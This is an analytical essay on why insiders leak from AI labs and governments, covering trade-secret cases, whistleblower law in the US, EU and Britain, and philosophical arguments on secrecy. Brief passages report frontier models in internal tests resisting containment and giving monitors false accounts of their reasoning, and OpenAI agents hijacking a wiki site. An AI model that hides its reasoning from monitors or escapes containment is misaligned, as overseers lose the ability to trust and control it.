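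Ding's lawyers replied that prosecutors had no evidence that he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government. One of them told the jury that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The jury convicted him of both espionage and theft. The judge later overturned the espionage convictions, but that did not weaken the evidence that Ding hoped to make money, because the espionage counts differ from the theft counts only in requiring a connection to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. In September 2026 the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former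 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The Justice Department's account of Ding's trial says he copied the files and made sales pitches, but it doesn't describe him handing the files to anyone. He may have stolen them without leaking them.

A similar case at xAI remains an allegation. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of shares in late July, copied trade secrets to his own devices the day he received the last of the money, and resigned three days later to take a job at OpenAI. The company says it found the copying in its security logs two weeks after that, and that Li confessed in a handwritten note with a criminal lawyer present. By early September he also faced a criminal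 inquiry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025).

If xAI's account is accurate, Li probably wanted an advantage in his next job, and nothing in the account suggests that he had any wrongdoing to expose. xAI also sued OpenAI for allegedly encouraging xAI engineers to steal, but a judge dismissed that suit for the second time in June 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a recruit about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. Her ruling concerned OpenAI's conduct and did not settle what Li had done.

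### Unknown motives and accidents

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for access and accepted non-commercial terms. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, making the model available to anyone. The leaker's identity and motive are not publicly known. The person may have believed that powerful AI should belong to everyone, wanted to impress strangers, or simply found the application process inconvenient. Meta had already sent the weights to outside researchers, so the leaker may not have worked there. The leak spread a technical secret and exposed no misconduct, so it does not fit the description of whistleblowing well, even if the leaker acted out of sincere belief.

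Some leaks are accidental and so have no motive. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it had accidentally released internal code for Claude Code, its programming assistant. A file in version 2.1.88 let users read more than 512,000 lines of source code, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. Days earlier, the company had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, Fortune (2026) reported, including a draft blog post about Mythos, an unreleased model that posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. If an employee had given that draft to a reporter, many people would have assumed the employee acted from conscience.

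The motive is also unknown in a pending criminal case against an OpenAI engineer. US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national, on 9 October 2026. The complaint alleges that he hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). Officials called this an effort to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, and pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026).

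Alfozan's lawyer says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors say it is wrong to presume that their investigation is complete. A judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). No court has yet decided whether he planted the device, so it would be unfair to guess at a motive.

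### The Axios report of November 2026

On the day of that bail hearing, Axios published a very different kind of disclosure, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. In internal tests, the models had become difficult or impossible to contain, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false version of it. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

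Mills says these sources include people inside and outside the two labs, but does not say how many of each. They disclosed information about risk that would not help anyone build a model. Some of it was close to what the companies' leaders were already saying. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead had quoted an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to the effect that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

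The sources went further than their leaders in telling Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Some thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Believing this is a good reason of conscience to talk to a reporter, but the same person could easily have a more tactical reason too, if they had just lost an internal argument about a release. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay its releases.

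### What anonymity hides about motive

Readers of an anonymously sourced story cannot find out when the source first objected, whether they complained to a manager, or whether they have shares, a lawsuit or an offer from a competitor. The reporter may know but often cannot print it without identifying the source. AIWI asserts that internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem in the anonymous cases it highlights. This may be right, but it does not show that any of the sources tried to use those channels.

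Anonymity also hides rivalry as a motive. After more than 250 interviews, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter described alleged lies to OpenAI's board. According to AIWI, these allegations later featured in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Musk, who owns a competing lab. Some of the people interviewed may have wanted to help him, and others may have been dismayed that their words were useful to him, but an outsider can't tell them apart.

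Some critics suspect more broadly that alarming talk is good for business. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful the model is. Strict safety rules may also suit a rich lab, because it can afford to comply and a small competitor may not. On this view, some apparent leaks about frightening models could be planted by the companies, and even sincere employees could be giving their company free publicity.

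Alarm can also be bad for business. Shortly before Anthropic listed its shares in 2026, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei criticising his "alarmist approach". *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno asked how Amodei could invite Americans to invest their savings in a product that might lead to their extinction. Moreno cited Jacob Coxon's resignation and an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI has a more than 10 per cent chance of killing everyone within a decade. Employees' warnings had become a political problem for their employer, but Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, so the warnings had evidently not deterred them.

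The suspicion of publicity-seeking is more plausible for chief executives' speeches than for the Axios story. A company looking for publicity would be unlikely to have its staff call their bosses out of touch or demand an end to training. An employee who owns shares might still benefit from a story about how powerful an unreleased model is. That is a reason to check the claims especially carefully, but it doesn't show that the employee spoke for the money.

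### What can be said about proportions

Nobody knows what share of AI lab leaks comes from conscience, because there is no reliable count of leaks. Some thefts go unnoticed, some tips never become stories, and stories that executives plant can look like leaks. Existing collections of cases also favour particular motives. People who search for whistleblowers will mostly find moral concern, while prosecutors and company lawyers will mostly find people who hoped to profit, because they pursue the loss of valuable technology. If the two sets of cases were combined, the share of each motive would mainly depend on how hard each side had looked.

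Of the 30 anonymous stories that AIWI tracked, 14 were not about safety. Of the 16 that were, three were largely business news and four relied at least partly on outsiders. AIWI is a whistleblowing organisation, so its list probably leaves out most routine reports about products, hiring and fund-raising. This suggests that conscience probably accounts for a minority of all anonymous stories about AI companies, which would match Pozen's judgement about government leaks.

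Conscience is probably the most common motive for leaks about danger or serious misconduct. The sources usually had little to gain, and they disclosed what a worried person would choose to disclose. For most of them, there is no better evidence of motive. More may emerge if some sources eventually identify themselves, as Mark Felt did three decades after Watergate, although people still argue about why he leaked.

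## What does each kind of insider risk, and what does the law protect?

The risks a leaker faces depend largely on whose secrets they hold. A government employee who gives a newspaper a classified document risks years in prison. An AI lab employee who gives it a company document is more likely to lose a job and some shares, and perhaps be sued. In both settings, American law protects some reports to officials but almost no leaks to the press.

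### The Espionage Act

Prosecutors usually charge leakers under section 793 of the Espionage Act. *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* (Mulligan and Elsea, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, explains what they must prove. The defendant must have held information about national defence and wilfully given it to someone not entitled to receive it. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant had reason to believe the information could harm the United States or help a foreign nation, but only if the defendant passed it on without a document, for instance in conversation. Each count carries up to ten years in prison.

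The information must be closely held and potentially damaging, but it doesn't have to be marked classified. Judges rarely question the government's view of the damage. In 2006 one judge required proof that a defendant who passed on information had meant to harm the United States or help a foreign government, but later courts have declined to require an intent to do harm.

The offence depends on what the person did and knew, so a good reason for leaking, such as the public's need to know, is not a defence. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the judge ruled the question irrelevant. Mulligan and Elsea found that nobody has ever been acquitted on the ground that the public interest justified an unlawful disclosure. Some leakers have escaped conviction or faced lesser charges for other reasons, such as government misconduct in Ellsberg's case. A judge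 can still consider motive at sentencing.

### Official channels for intelligence staff

Under a 1998 law, an intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates abuses inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must follow the agency's instructions for contacting them securely.

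Urgent concerns include serious abuses, violations of law and false statements to Congress about intelligence activities. Snowden could at least have tried to report Clapper's testimony as an urgent concern. But the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so it would have been little use to someone like Ellsberg, who thought a war should end.

Protection from reprisals is also weak. Intelligence contractors had no clear protection of their own until January 2018, more than four years after Snowden, a contractor, fled. Complaints about reprisals mostly go to inspectors general and agency heads, not to a court. Whistleblower law gives officials only some relief from discipline, as the Congressional Research Service notes in a guide to leak offences, and it does not excuse a crime.

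Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies are better protected if the information isn't classified. Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government planned to take marshals off overnight flights to save money. His agency fired him, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that whistleblower law could protect him because the disclosure was forbidden only by a regulation, not by a statute. That law covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" even when nobody has broken a law. Few AI lab employees have a comparable right to talk to a reporter.

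### What an AI lab employee stands to lose

Most American employers can dismiss people for almost any reason, including talking to the press. A dismissed employee usually forfeits shares that have not yet vested, and until May 2024 OpenAI threatened vested equity too, as Kokotajlo found. The company can also sue for breach of a non-disclosure agreement and, if the information was a trade secret, under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. If the employee acted wilfully and maliciously in a trade-secret case, the court can add a penalty of up to twice the damages.

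Prosecution is possible, but trade-secret theft is a poor fit for a leak of conscience. Prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Linwei Ding's pitches to investors were good evidence of an intended economic benefit. An engineer who gives a reporter the results of a failed safety test may well hurt the company, but prosecutors would struggle to show that the engineer meant anyone to profit.

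| Offence or claim | What the accuser has to prove | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, section 793 | Wilful disclosure of national defence information to someone not entitled to it | 10 years a count |
| Espionage Act, section 794 | Disclosure to a foreign government, with intent or reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in some cases |
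| Atomic Energy Act | Disclosure of restricted nuclear data with intent to harm the United States or help a foreign nation | Life |
| Trade-secret theft | Intent to benefit someone other than the owner, and intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer | 10 years a count |
| Economic espionage | Theft of a trade secret with intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government | 15 years a count |
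| Breach of a non-disclosure agreement | That the agreement covered the information, and usually some loss | Damages or a court order, but no prison |

Trade-secret theft and violations of section 793 both carry a maximum sentence of ten years, but the available defences differ. A trade-secret defendant can tell the jury that he only wanted to warn people, since that bears on whether he committed the crime. The same argument is no defence for someone who handed over a classified document.

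### Confidential reports about lawbreaking

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also gives people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The same immunity applies when they include the secret in a court document filed under seal. It doesn't cover disclosures to the press or reports of dangers that break no law, and it doesn't stop an employer from firing the person.

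The immunity may not even end a lawsuit quickly. In 2016 the insurer Unum sued Timothy Loftus, an employee who had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. Loftus invoked the immunity, but the judge let the case continue because it was not yet clear what the documents contained or how he meant to use them. Someone who copies an entire drive and sorts it later would therefore be taking a risk.

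A separate rule forbids hindering anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over the wording of its confidentiality statements, although the SEC knew of no employee they had silenced. The SEC has also enforced the rule against private companies. The rule covers telling the SEC that a lab misled investors about its safety tests, for example, but it doesn't cover a report to a newspaper or a report about a lawful danger that the company has described honestly.

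### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law with whistleblower protections written for frontier AI. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including the leading labs. These developers may not use contracts to stop a "covered employee" from reporting to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, and may not punish the employee for doing so.

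A covered employee is one whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Safety testers qualify, but contractors don't, and an engineer who gathers training data, as Balaji did, probably doesn't either. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted.

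The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53, for example by failing to follow the safety framework the law requires large developers to publish, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The second ground can cover a danger that breaks no law, but the danger has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues contrast this standard with the broader one that already protects federal civil servants.

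SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee does less harm when a lab breaks the law, because California's older whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a violation of state or federal law to a government agency. SB 53 is itself a state law, so an engineer outside the safety team can safely report that the lab has ignored its published framework. That engineer can't safely report a danger that breaks no law, however large. Neither statute protects a disclosure to the press.

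### Europe

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects people who learned of a breach through their work, including contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff, regardless of their motive for reporting it. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and a non-disclosure agreement can't take away that right.

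Unlike SB 53, the directive sometimes protects disclosure to the press. It protects people who report to an authority first and go public if the authority takes no appropriate action, normally within three months. People can go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if they have reason to think that the authority will retaliate or is colluding with the company.

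The directive covers breaches of EU law, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but it does not cover dangers that involve no such breach. This limit matters less for the most powerful AI models, because the AI Act requires their developers to assess and reduce serious risks. A lab that knowingly ignores such a risk may be breaking the law in Europe while doing nothing illegal in most of the United States. But an employee in San Francisco probably could not use a European country's law to fight a dismissal there.

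Google DeepMind is based in London, outside the EU. British law protects workers who reveal a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. It can also protect workers who go to a newspaper, if they are not acting for personal gain, the disclosure is reasonable, and, usually, they have already raised the matter or have good reason to fear doing so. On paper, a safety researcher in London therefore has a stronger right to warn than one in San Francisco.

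### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill much of the gap in American law. It would protect reports that a company has broken the law or has failed to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of an "AI security vulnerability", a lapse that could let someone steal the technology. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the bill covers former employees and independent contractors, who would not have to prove that anyone broke a law.

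The bill would protect reports made inside the company and to federal officials or Congress. Bullock and Arnold note that it would not cover reports to the media or watchdog groups, and probably not reports about highly speculative harms. They think this is sensible, because a broader law might let resentful employees give technical secrets to competitors. Employees could not sign these rights away. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, an employee who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice their lost pay.

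In early December 2026 the bill is still a proposal. Legisletter recorded no action on it from the day it was introduced and referred to a committee until June 2026. That month Grassley and Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate's had got no further than the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Separate negotiations over a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled in the Senate by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Grassley's bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

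Some lab employees may already have part of the protection the bill would give them. Federal law protects employees of government contractors who tell Congress, an inspector general or certain other officials about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and several labs have federal contracts. A court might require the danger to be connected to the contract, so an employee would be unwise to rely on this law without legal advice.

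### One memo, three recipients

Bullock and Arnold imagine a lab whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Suppose a safety tester in San Francisco writes a memo about such a model. The model could shut down hospital computers, and the tester expects tens of millions of dollars in damage and danger to some patients. Its safeguards are easy to bypass, but managers plan to release it anyway. The memo contains no weights or training methods, and nothing in it shows that the lab has broken an American law.

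The tester could give the memo to a regulator, to an outside evaluator that the lab has not authorised to see it, or to a newspaper. The table shows how each law would treat the tester. The European rows assume that the tester works in an EU country or in Britain.

| Law | Regulator or other official | Outside evaluator | Newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage Act, if the memo were a defence secret | Lawful through the official channels, otherwise a crime | Crime | Crime |
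| Trade-secret immunity | Not protected without suspected lawbreaking | Not protected | Not protected |
| SEC rule | Protected only if the memo suggests a securities violation and goes to the SEC | Not protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 | Not protected, because the expected harm is too small | Not protected | Not protected |
| EU directive | Protected if the lab has breached the AI Act | Probably not protected | Protected in limited cases, and only for a breach |
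| British law | Probably protected, if the official is on an approved list | Protected only under strict conditions | Protected only under strict conditions |
| US contractor law | Perhaps protected, if the lab has a federal contract | Not protected | Not protected |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | Protected, if the official is a federal one | Not protected | Not protected |

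The results would change if the lab's published framework had promised to delay any model with such weak safeguards. The memo would then be evidence that the lab had violated SB 53. The tester could safely take it to the attorney general and would also have trade-secret immunity. If the lab had boasted of the framework to investors, the SEC rule might apply as well. Employees are therefore better protected at labs that make firm promises, because a vague framework leaves them little to report.

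A broken promise wouldn't help an American tester who went to the newspaper or the evaluator. The second case is odd, because a specialist evaluator could probably judge the memo better than most regulators and would be more discreet than a reporter. Disclosure to the evaluator is safe only with the lab's permission, and OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed in October 2026 disagree about how far such permission extends.

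### From penalty to motive

People tend to admire leakers who risk prison, and the risk gives some reason to think them sincere. Suppose that 40 officials know about a secret programme. With no penalty, 20 would leak from conscience and 20 from vanity or for advantage. A mild penalty might deter half of each group, leaving ten of each, so the fact that someone leaked would be no evidence of their motive. A heavy penalty might leave five leakers from the first group and one from the second, raising the chance that any given leaker was sincere from one in two to five in six.

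These numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on their built-in assumption that a heavy penalty deters selfish people more than conscientious ones. This is plausible when the motive is vanity or a small advantage, since few people would accept ten years in prison to impress a reporter. It is much less plausible when the motive is hatred, and it fails for people who don't expect to get caught.

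A light penalty is not evidence against conscience, as the same numbers show. Ten conscientious officials spoke when the penalty was mild, and only five when it was heavy. The five who spoke only under the mild penalty were just as sincere, but an outsider would have found it harder to tell them from people who leaked for advantage. An AI employee who risks only a job may be as sincere as Ellsberg, but outsiders need other evidence of it, such as an early record of the objection.

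Maximum sentences are also a poor measure of what a leaker expected to suffer. Prosecutors charge so few leakers that an anonymous official could reasonably think prison unlikely. Kokotajlo signed his name and expected to lose a known sum. His possible loss was far less severe than ten years in prison, but it was much more certain, and that certainty matters a good deal in judging his motive.

Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, which also makes an employee's motives harder to judge. That is not a reason to oppose it, since regulators need the information more than the public needs proof of the employee's virtue. Someone who ignores a protected channel and goes to a newspaper takes a greater risk but isn't necessarily more sincere, since they may distrust the regulator or may want publicity.

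### If a lab's work were classified

The US government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Most of what AI labs know doesn't qualify, but some of it could if a lab has a defence or intelligence contract. Nuclear weapon design is an exception because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it no matter who works it out. A lab that tests whether its model can help design a nuclear bomb may need to handle this restricted information.

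Section 793 of the U.S. Code, *Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*, applies to "whoever" has national defence information, so a lab engineer would face the same penalty as an NSA analyst. If the tester's memo were classified, the tester could no longer send it to California's attorney general, because a state official is not normally entitled to read it. The trade-secret immunity would not be a defence to a charge under the Espionage Act. The EU directive leaves classified information to national law, and British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime.

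The tester would have to go to inspectors general and congressional committees instead. Federal law already protects defence contractors' employees from reprisal for reporting dangers to these bodies, with an exception for intelligence work. In 2026 the Senate passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025*, which is meant to protect these employees when a federal employee orders the reprisal. Legal advice would also be harder to get than before, because the tester's lawyer would need a security clearance to read the memo.

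## Is a company's secrecy as legitimate as a state's?

American law punishes a leak of defence secrets far more severely than a leak of company documents. One possible reason is that a democratic state has a better right to its secrets, since voters choose the government and nobody outside OpenAI chooses its managers. But the checks on state secrecy have often failed, and someone who leaks from a company also breaks a promise.

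### The case for state secrecy

The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Secrets* (1982) that secrets, unlike lies, do not always need a justification. Lee's *Bok*, a page of notes on her work, quotes her on this point and on people's need for some control over secrecy to protect who they are, what they intend, what they do and what they own. She also warned that secret practices "tend to spread and invite abuse", a line that Kirkus Reviews quoted when the book appeared.

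Keeping a state's secrets needs more justification than keeping a diary private, because state secrets concern what officials do with other people's money and lives. Secrecy is easiest to justify when publication would get people killed. In *Just and Unjust Leaks*, Walzer gives the example of the date of D-Day, which the Allies could hide from the Germans only by hiding it from almost everyone else.

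Democratic authority is a broader ground for state secrecy. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, argues that citizens of a democracy have a duty to respect how it allocates power, including the power to decide what stays secret. An unelected leaker overrules that decision. Delmas calls such leaks "political vigilantism" and thinks they are wrong unless something outweighs the duty. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska holds that secrecy can be a legitimate use of democratic authority rather than a suspension of it, according to Leiden University's *State Secrecy and Democracy*.

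### Judging what nobody can see

As a student, the political theorist Rahul Sagar researched India's decision to build nuclear weapons. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Do we have the right to know what's done in our name?* recounts that a senior official told him everything he needed to know was in a folder the official could not show him. Citizens are in Sagar's position whenever a government says that a secret is necessary. They can't judge that claim without seeing the secret, and revealing it might do the damage that the secrecy was meant to prevent.

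The usual justification for state secrecy is that legislators and judges review secret information on the public's behalf. *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) describes how poorly they did so at the NSA. From 2006 a secret court approved the agency's collection of Americans' phone records, but it appears not to have considered whether the programme was constitutional until August 2013, two months after Snowden's first disclosures. In 2009 one of its judges wrote that the NSA had broken the court's privacy safeguards so often that they had "never functioned effectively". Two senators who knew about the programme could give the public only vague hints.

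Intelligence chiefs claimed that the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had helped to foil 54 terrorist plots. A Senate inquiry after the leaks found that it had been decisive in one case at most, which involved a transfer of $8,500 to a Somali militant group. Within six months of the leaks, members of Congress had introduced nineteen reform bills. This is good evidence that overseers scrutinised the programme much less while the public didn't know about it, though it doesn't prove that the programme was illegal, a question on which federal judges disagreed.

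Sagar came to a similar view in his book *Secrets and Leaks*. According to New Statesman's *Reviewing politics* (2013), he argues that judges and lawmakers defer too much to the executive. Even a new president has little reason to expose a predecessor's abuses, because a scandal brings demands for oversight that would constrain the new president too. He concludes that the public has to rely on individual whistleblowers.

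Even after a leak, outsiders cannot fully assess the harm it has done, as Sagar (2013) points out in *Creaky Leviathan*. Snowden's disclosures, for example, may have helped China hide its plans for the South China Sea, and a government would have good reason not to publicize such damage. Sagar therefore wants people to judge each disclosure by whether it revealed serious wrongdoing. This is easier than weighing every consequence, but a leak that exposes a real crime can still get an informant killed.

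Officials' treatment of leaks also weakens the case for secrecy. They rarely prosecute leakers, and Pozen argues that they tolerate leaks partly because they benefit from them. A White House that wants credit for drone strikes in Yemen, without the diplomatic trouble of admitting to them, can plant the story anonymously. But this works only if genuine leaks are common enough that readers can't be sure the story was planted. One White House official told Pozen that every significant national-security announcement came with "a structured layout of how we will do the leaking".

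Sagar doubts that shrewd observers are easily fooled, since they can ask whom a story helps. He thinks presidents hold back from punishing leakers mainly because they fear the press and civil-liberties groups, and because a crackdown would drive leakers to foreign publishers. His account explains Snowden's case better, since no president wanted those disclosures. Pozen's theory is more convincing for the everyday leaks that help somebody in power. Either way, officials who plant secrets when it suits them have little standing to call every unauthorised disclosure a betrayal.

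### What a company can claim

Companies usually defend their secrecy on grounds of property, contract and competition. A lab paid for its research, its staff promised to keep quiet about it, and it would have less reason to pay for more if rivals could copy the results at once. Bok thought a pledge of silence creates an obligation because the person making it gives up some freedom of action, according to Lee's summary, *Four Arguments for Confidentiality*. None of these grounds depends on a vote. Trade secrecy has drawbacks, such as keeping useful ideas from people who could improve them, but most commercial secrets do outsiders no harm.

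These grounds are much weaker when secrecy hides what a company is doing to other people. Katyal notes that courts often refuse to let defendants examine the source code of software that produced evidence against them, because the code is proprietary. She also describes a 2018 American Civil Liberties Union complaint about a Facebook tool that let employers advertise jobs such as roofing only to men. The women who missed these advertisements were hard to find because, as their lawyer said, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." They had the same problem as citizens shut out of state secrets, except that no legislative committee was reviewing Facebook's code on their behalf.

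Unlike most companies, AI labs can also claim that their secrecy protects the public. Criminals could misuse a powerful model's weights, and a hostile government or a careless rival could use its training methods to build their own. Aschenbrenner complained in part that OpenAI took this danger too lightly.

An AI lab can have a safety reason for secrecy without a public mandate. A private laboratory that stores a deadly virus should lock the freezer even if no law requires it, because the virus would kill just as many people either way. An AI lab has the same reason to secure a model that could help someone make a weapon.

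A lab may have good reasons to keep some things secret, but that does not give it the authority to decide, unchecked, which things those are. The company profits from hiding its failures and can call almost any embarrassment a security matter. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months but said nothing until independent researchers revealed the incident. A short silence can be sensible while a security flaw is being fixed, but months of silence are hard to defend on that ground. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

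AI labs do face some outside scrutiny. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access, though critics thought METR got too little time and information. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI invited the evaluators, and the official inquiries began only after things had gone wrong. Inspectors general, courts and committees have standing powers to oversee state secrecy. They often perform badly, but a lab's board is an even weaker check because it has a duty to the company as well as to the public.

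One way to test a lab's claim that its secrecy prevents misuse is to ask whether it would share the information in confidence with a public official who has the right expertise and security clearance. A lab that fears only misuse has little reason to refuse. If it refuses, it is more likely worried about competition or embarrassment, although it might reasonably worry that a government's computers are less secure than its own.

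A lab's claim that it needs secrecy to keep its methods from reckless rivals deserves more suspicion than its claim that it needs secrecy to keep them from criminals. Every company wants to keep its methods from competitors, and a lab that calls its competitors reckless has a great deal of money at stake. The lab may still be right, especially if the rival is a foreign army.

Labs are selective about secrecy too. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that labs let researchers boast about their results and attack rivals on X. OpenAI gave reporters an internal memo about the three researchers it had dismissed for mishandling information. This isn't hypocritical if the information is simply the company's property, since owners may share what they like, but it is more awkward if the company says it keeps secrets for everyone's safety.

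### When theorists accept a leak

Delmas thinks a leak from a democratic government can be justified if it exposes serious wrongdoing, or a policy the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should generally try lawful routes first, unless there is reason to think them useless, and should take serious care to limit the harm. She thinks Snowden had reason to consider lawful routes useless, because four NSA employees had already raised concerns through official channels and suffered for it. Prosecutors charged one of them, Thomas Drake, under the Espionage Act.

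Benkler wants Congress to create a criminal defence for leakers that would depend more on what the government did than on the leaker's motive. Leakers would have to show that they reasonably believed the material exposed substantial lawbreaking, or serious error, incompetence or malfeasance in the system. They would also have to take reasonable steps to limit harm and use a channel likely to reach the public.

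Samuel Morison, who gave a defence magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier, would not qualify. He said he wanted Americans to support more military spending, but the photographs exposed no American failure. In *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, Boot also favours a defence based on justification, and denies that individuals have a right to leak classified information.

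Walzer asks more of the leaker than Benkler does. He argues that a government whistleblower who wants to be seen as practising civil disobedience must first try to persuade people inside the government, then leak under her own name to recipients she has good reason to trust. She should also accept some punishment, though less if what she exposed was very bad.

Walzer does not think a sincere conscience is enough to justify a leak. It may justify one person's refusal to fight, but a leak affects many others, and the public cannot know how carefully the leaker has considered the risks. Her fellow citizens have to judge her afterwards. This is a useful warning for AI insiders, who may be very sure of predictions that their colleagues dispute.

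All three wrote mainly about governments, and Delmas treats corporate whistleblowing as a separate case. Some of their conditions apply to companies with little change, but others depend on the relationship between citizens and a state.

| Condition | Proposed by | Does it apply to a company? |
|---|---|---|
| The leak exposes serious wrongdoing or failure | Delmas, Benkler | Yes |
| The leak exposes a lawful policy that the public ought to debate | Delmas | Only if the policy puts outsiders at risk |
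| The leaker tries lawful or internal routes first | Delmas, Walzer | Yes, if there is a route that might work |
| The leaker limits the harm and chooses recipients carefully | Delmas, Benkler, Walzer | Yes, and very strictly for technical secrets |
| The material is likely to reach the public | Benkler | Often not |
| The leaker acts openly and accepts punishment | Walzer | Only in part |

Citizens are entitled to debate a lawful government policy because the government acts in their name. A company does not act in their name, so they are not entitled to know its pricing plans or hiring strategy. But if a lab decides to release a model that could help criminals shut down a hospital, the hospital's patients have a claim to know about the risk even if the release is legal.

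How well an internal reporting channel works depends on who runs it. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that OpenAI's whistleblowing channels go through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. Even so, the journalist who wrote it, who had worked on the Snowden documents, found that almost all his sources had tried an official channel before they came to him.

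Benkler's defence requires a leak to reach the public, which makes sense for governments because he expects public pressure to correct them. He would deny it to Lawrence Franklin, who passed government information to a pro-Israel lobbying group. The same rule would exclude a lab researcher who gave secrets privately to a safety organisation, even though a competent evaluator might stop a dangerous release without publishing anything. A better test for leaks of dangerous technical information is whether the recipient can act on the warning and keep the details safe.

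Walzer's demand that leakers act openly comes from the tradition of civil disobedience, in which people who break the law show respect for it by accepting the penalty. An employee does not owe an employer that kind of respect. Anonymity is therefore easier to excuse when someone leaks from a company than from a state, although the public can more easily question and believe a named source.

### Frances Haugen's documents

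Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages from the company's internal network before she left in 2021. She gave documents to the SEC and to *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories based on them that September. Her lawyers gave Congress redacted versions. In October she identified herself on television and testified to a Senate subcommittee.

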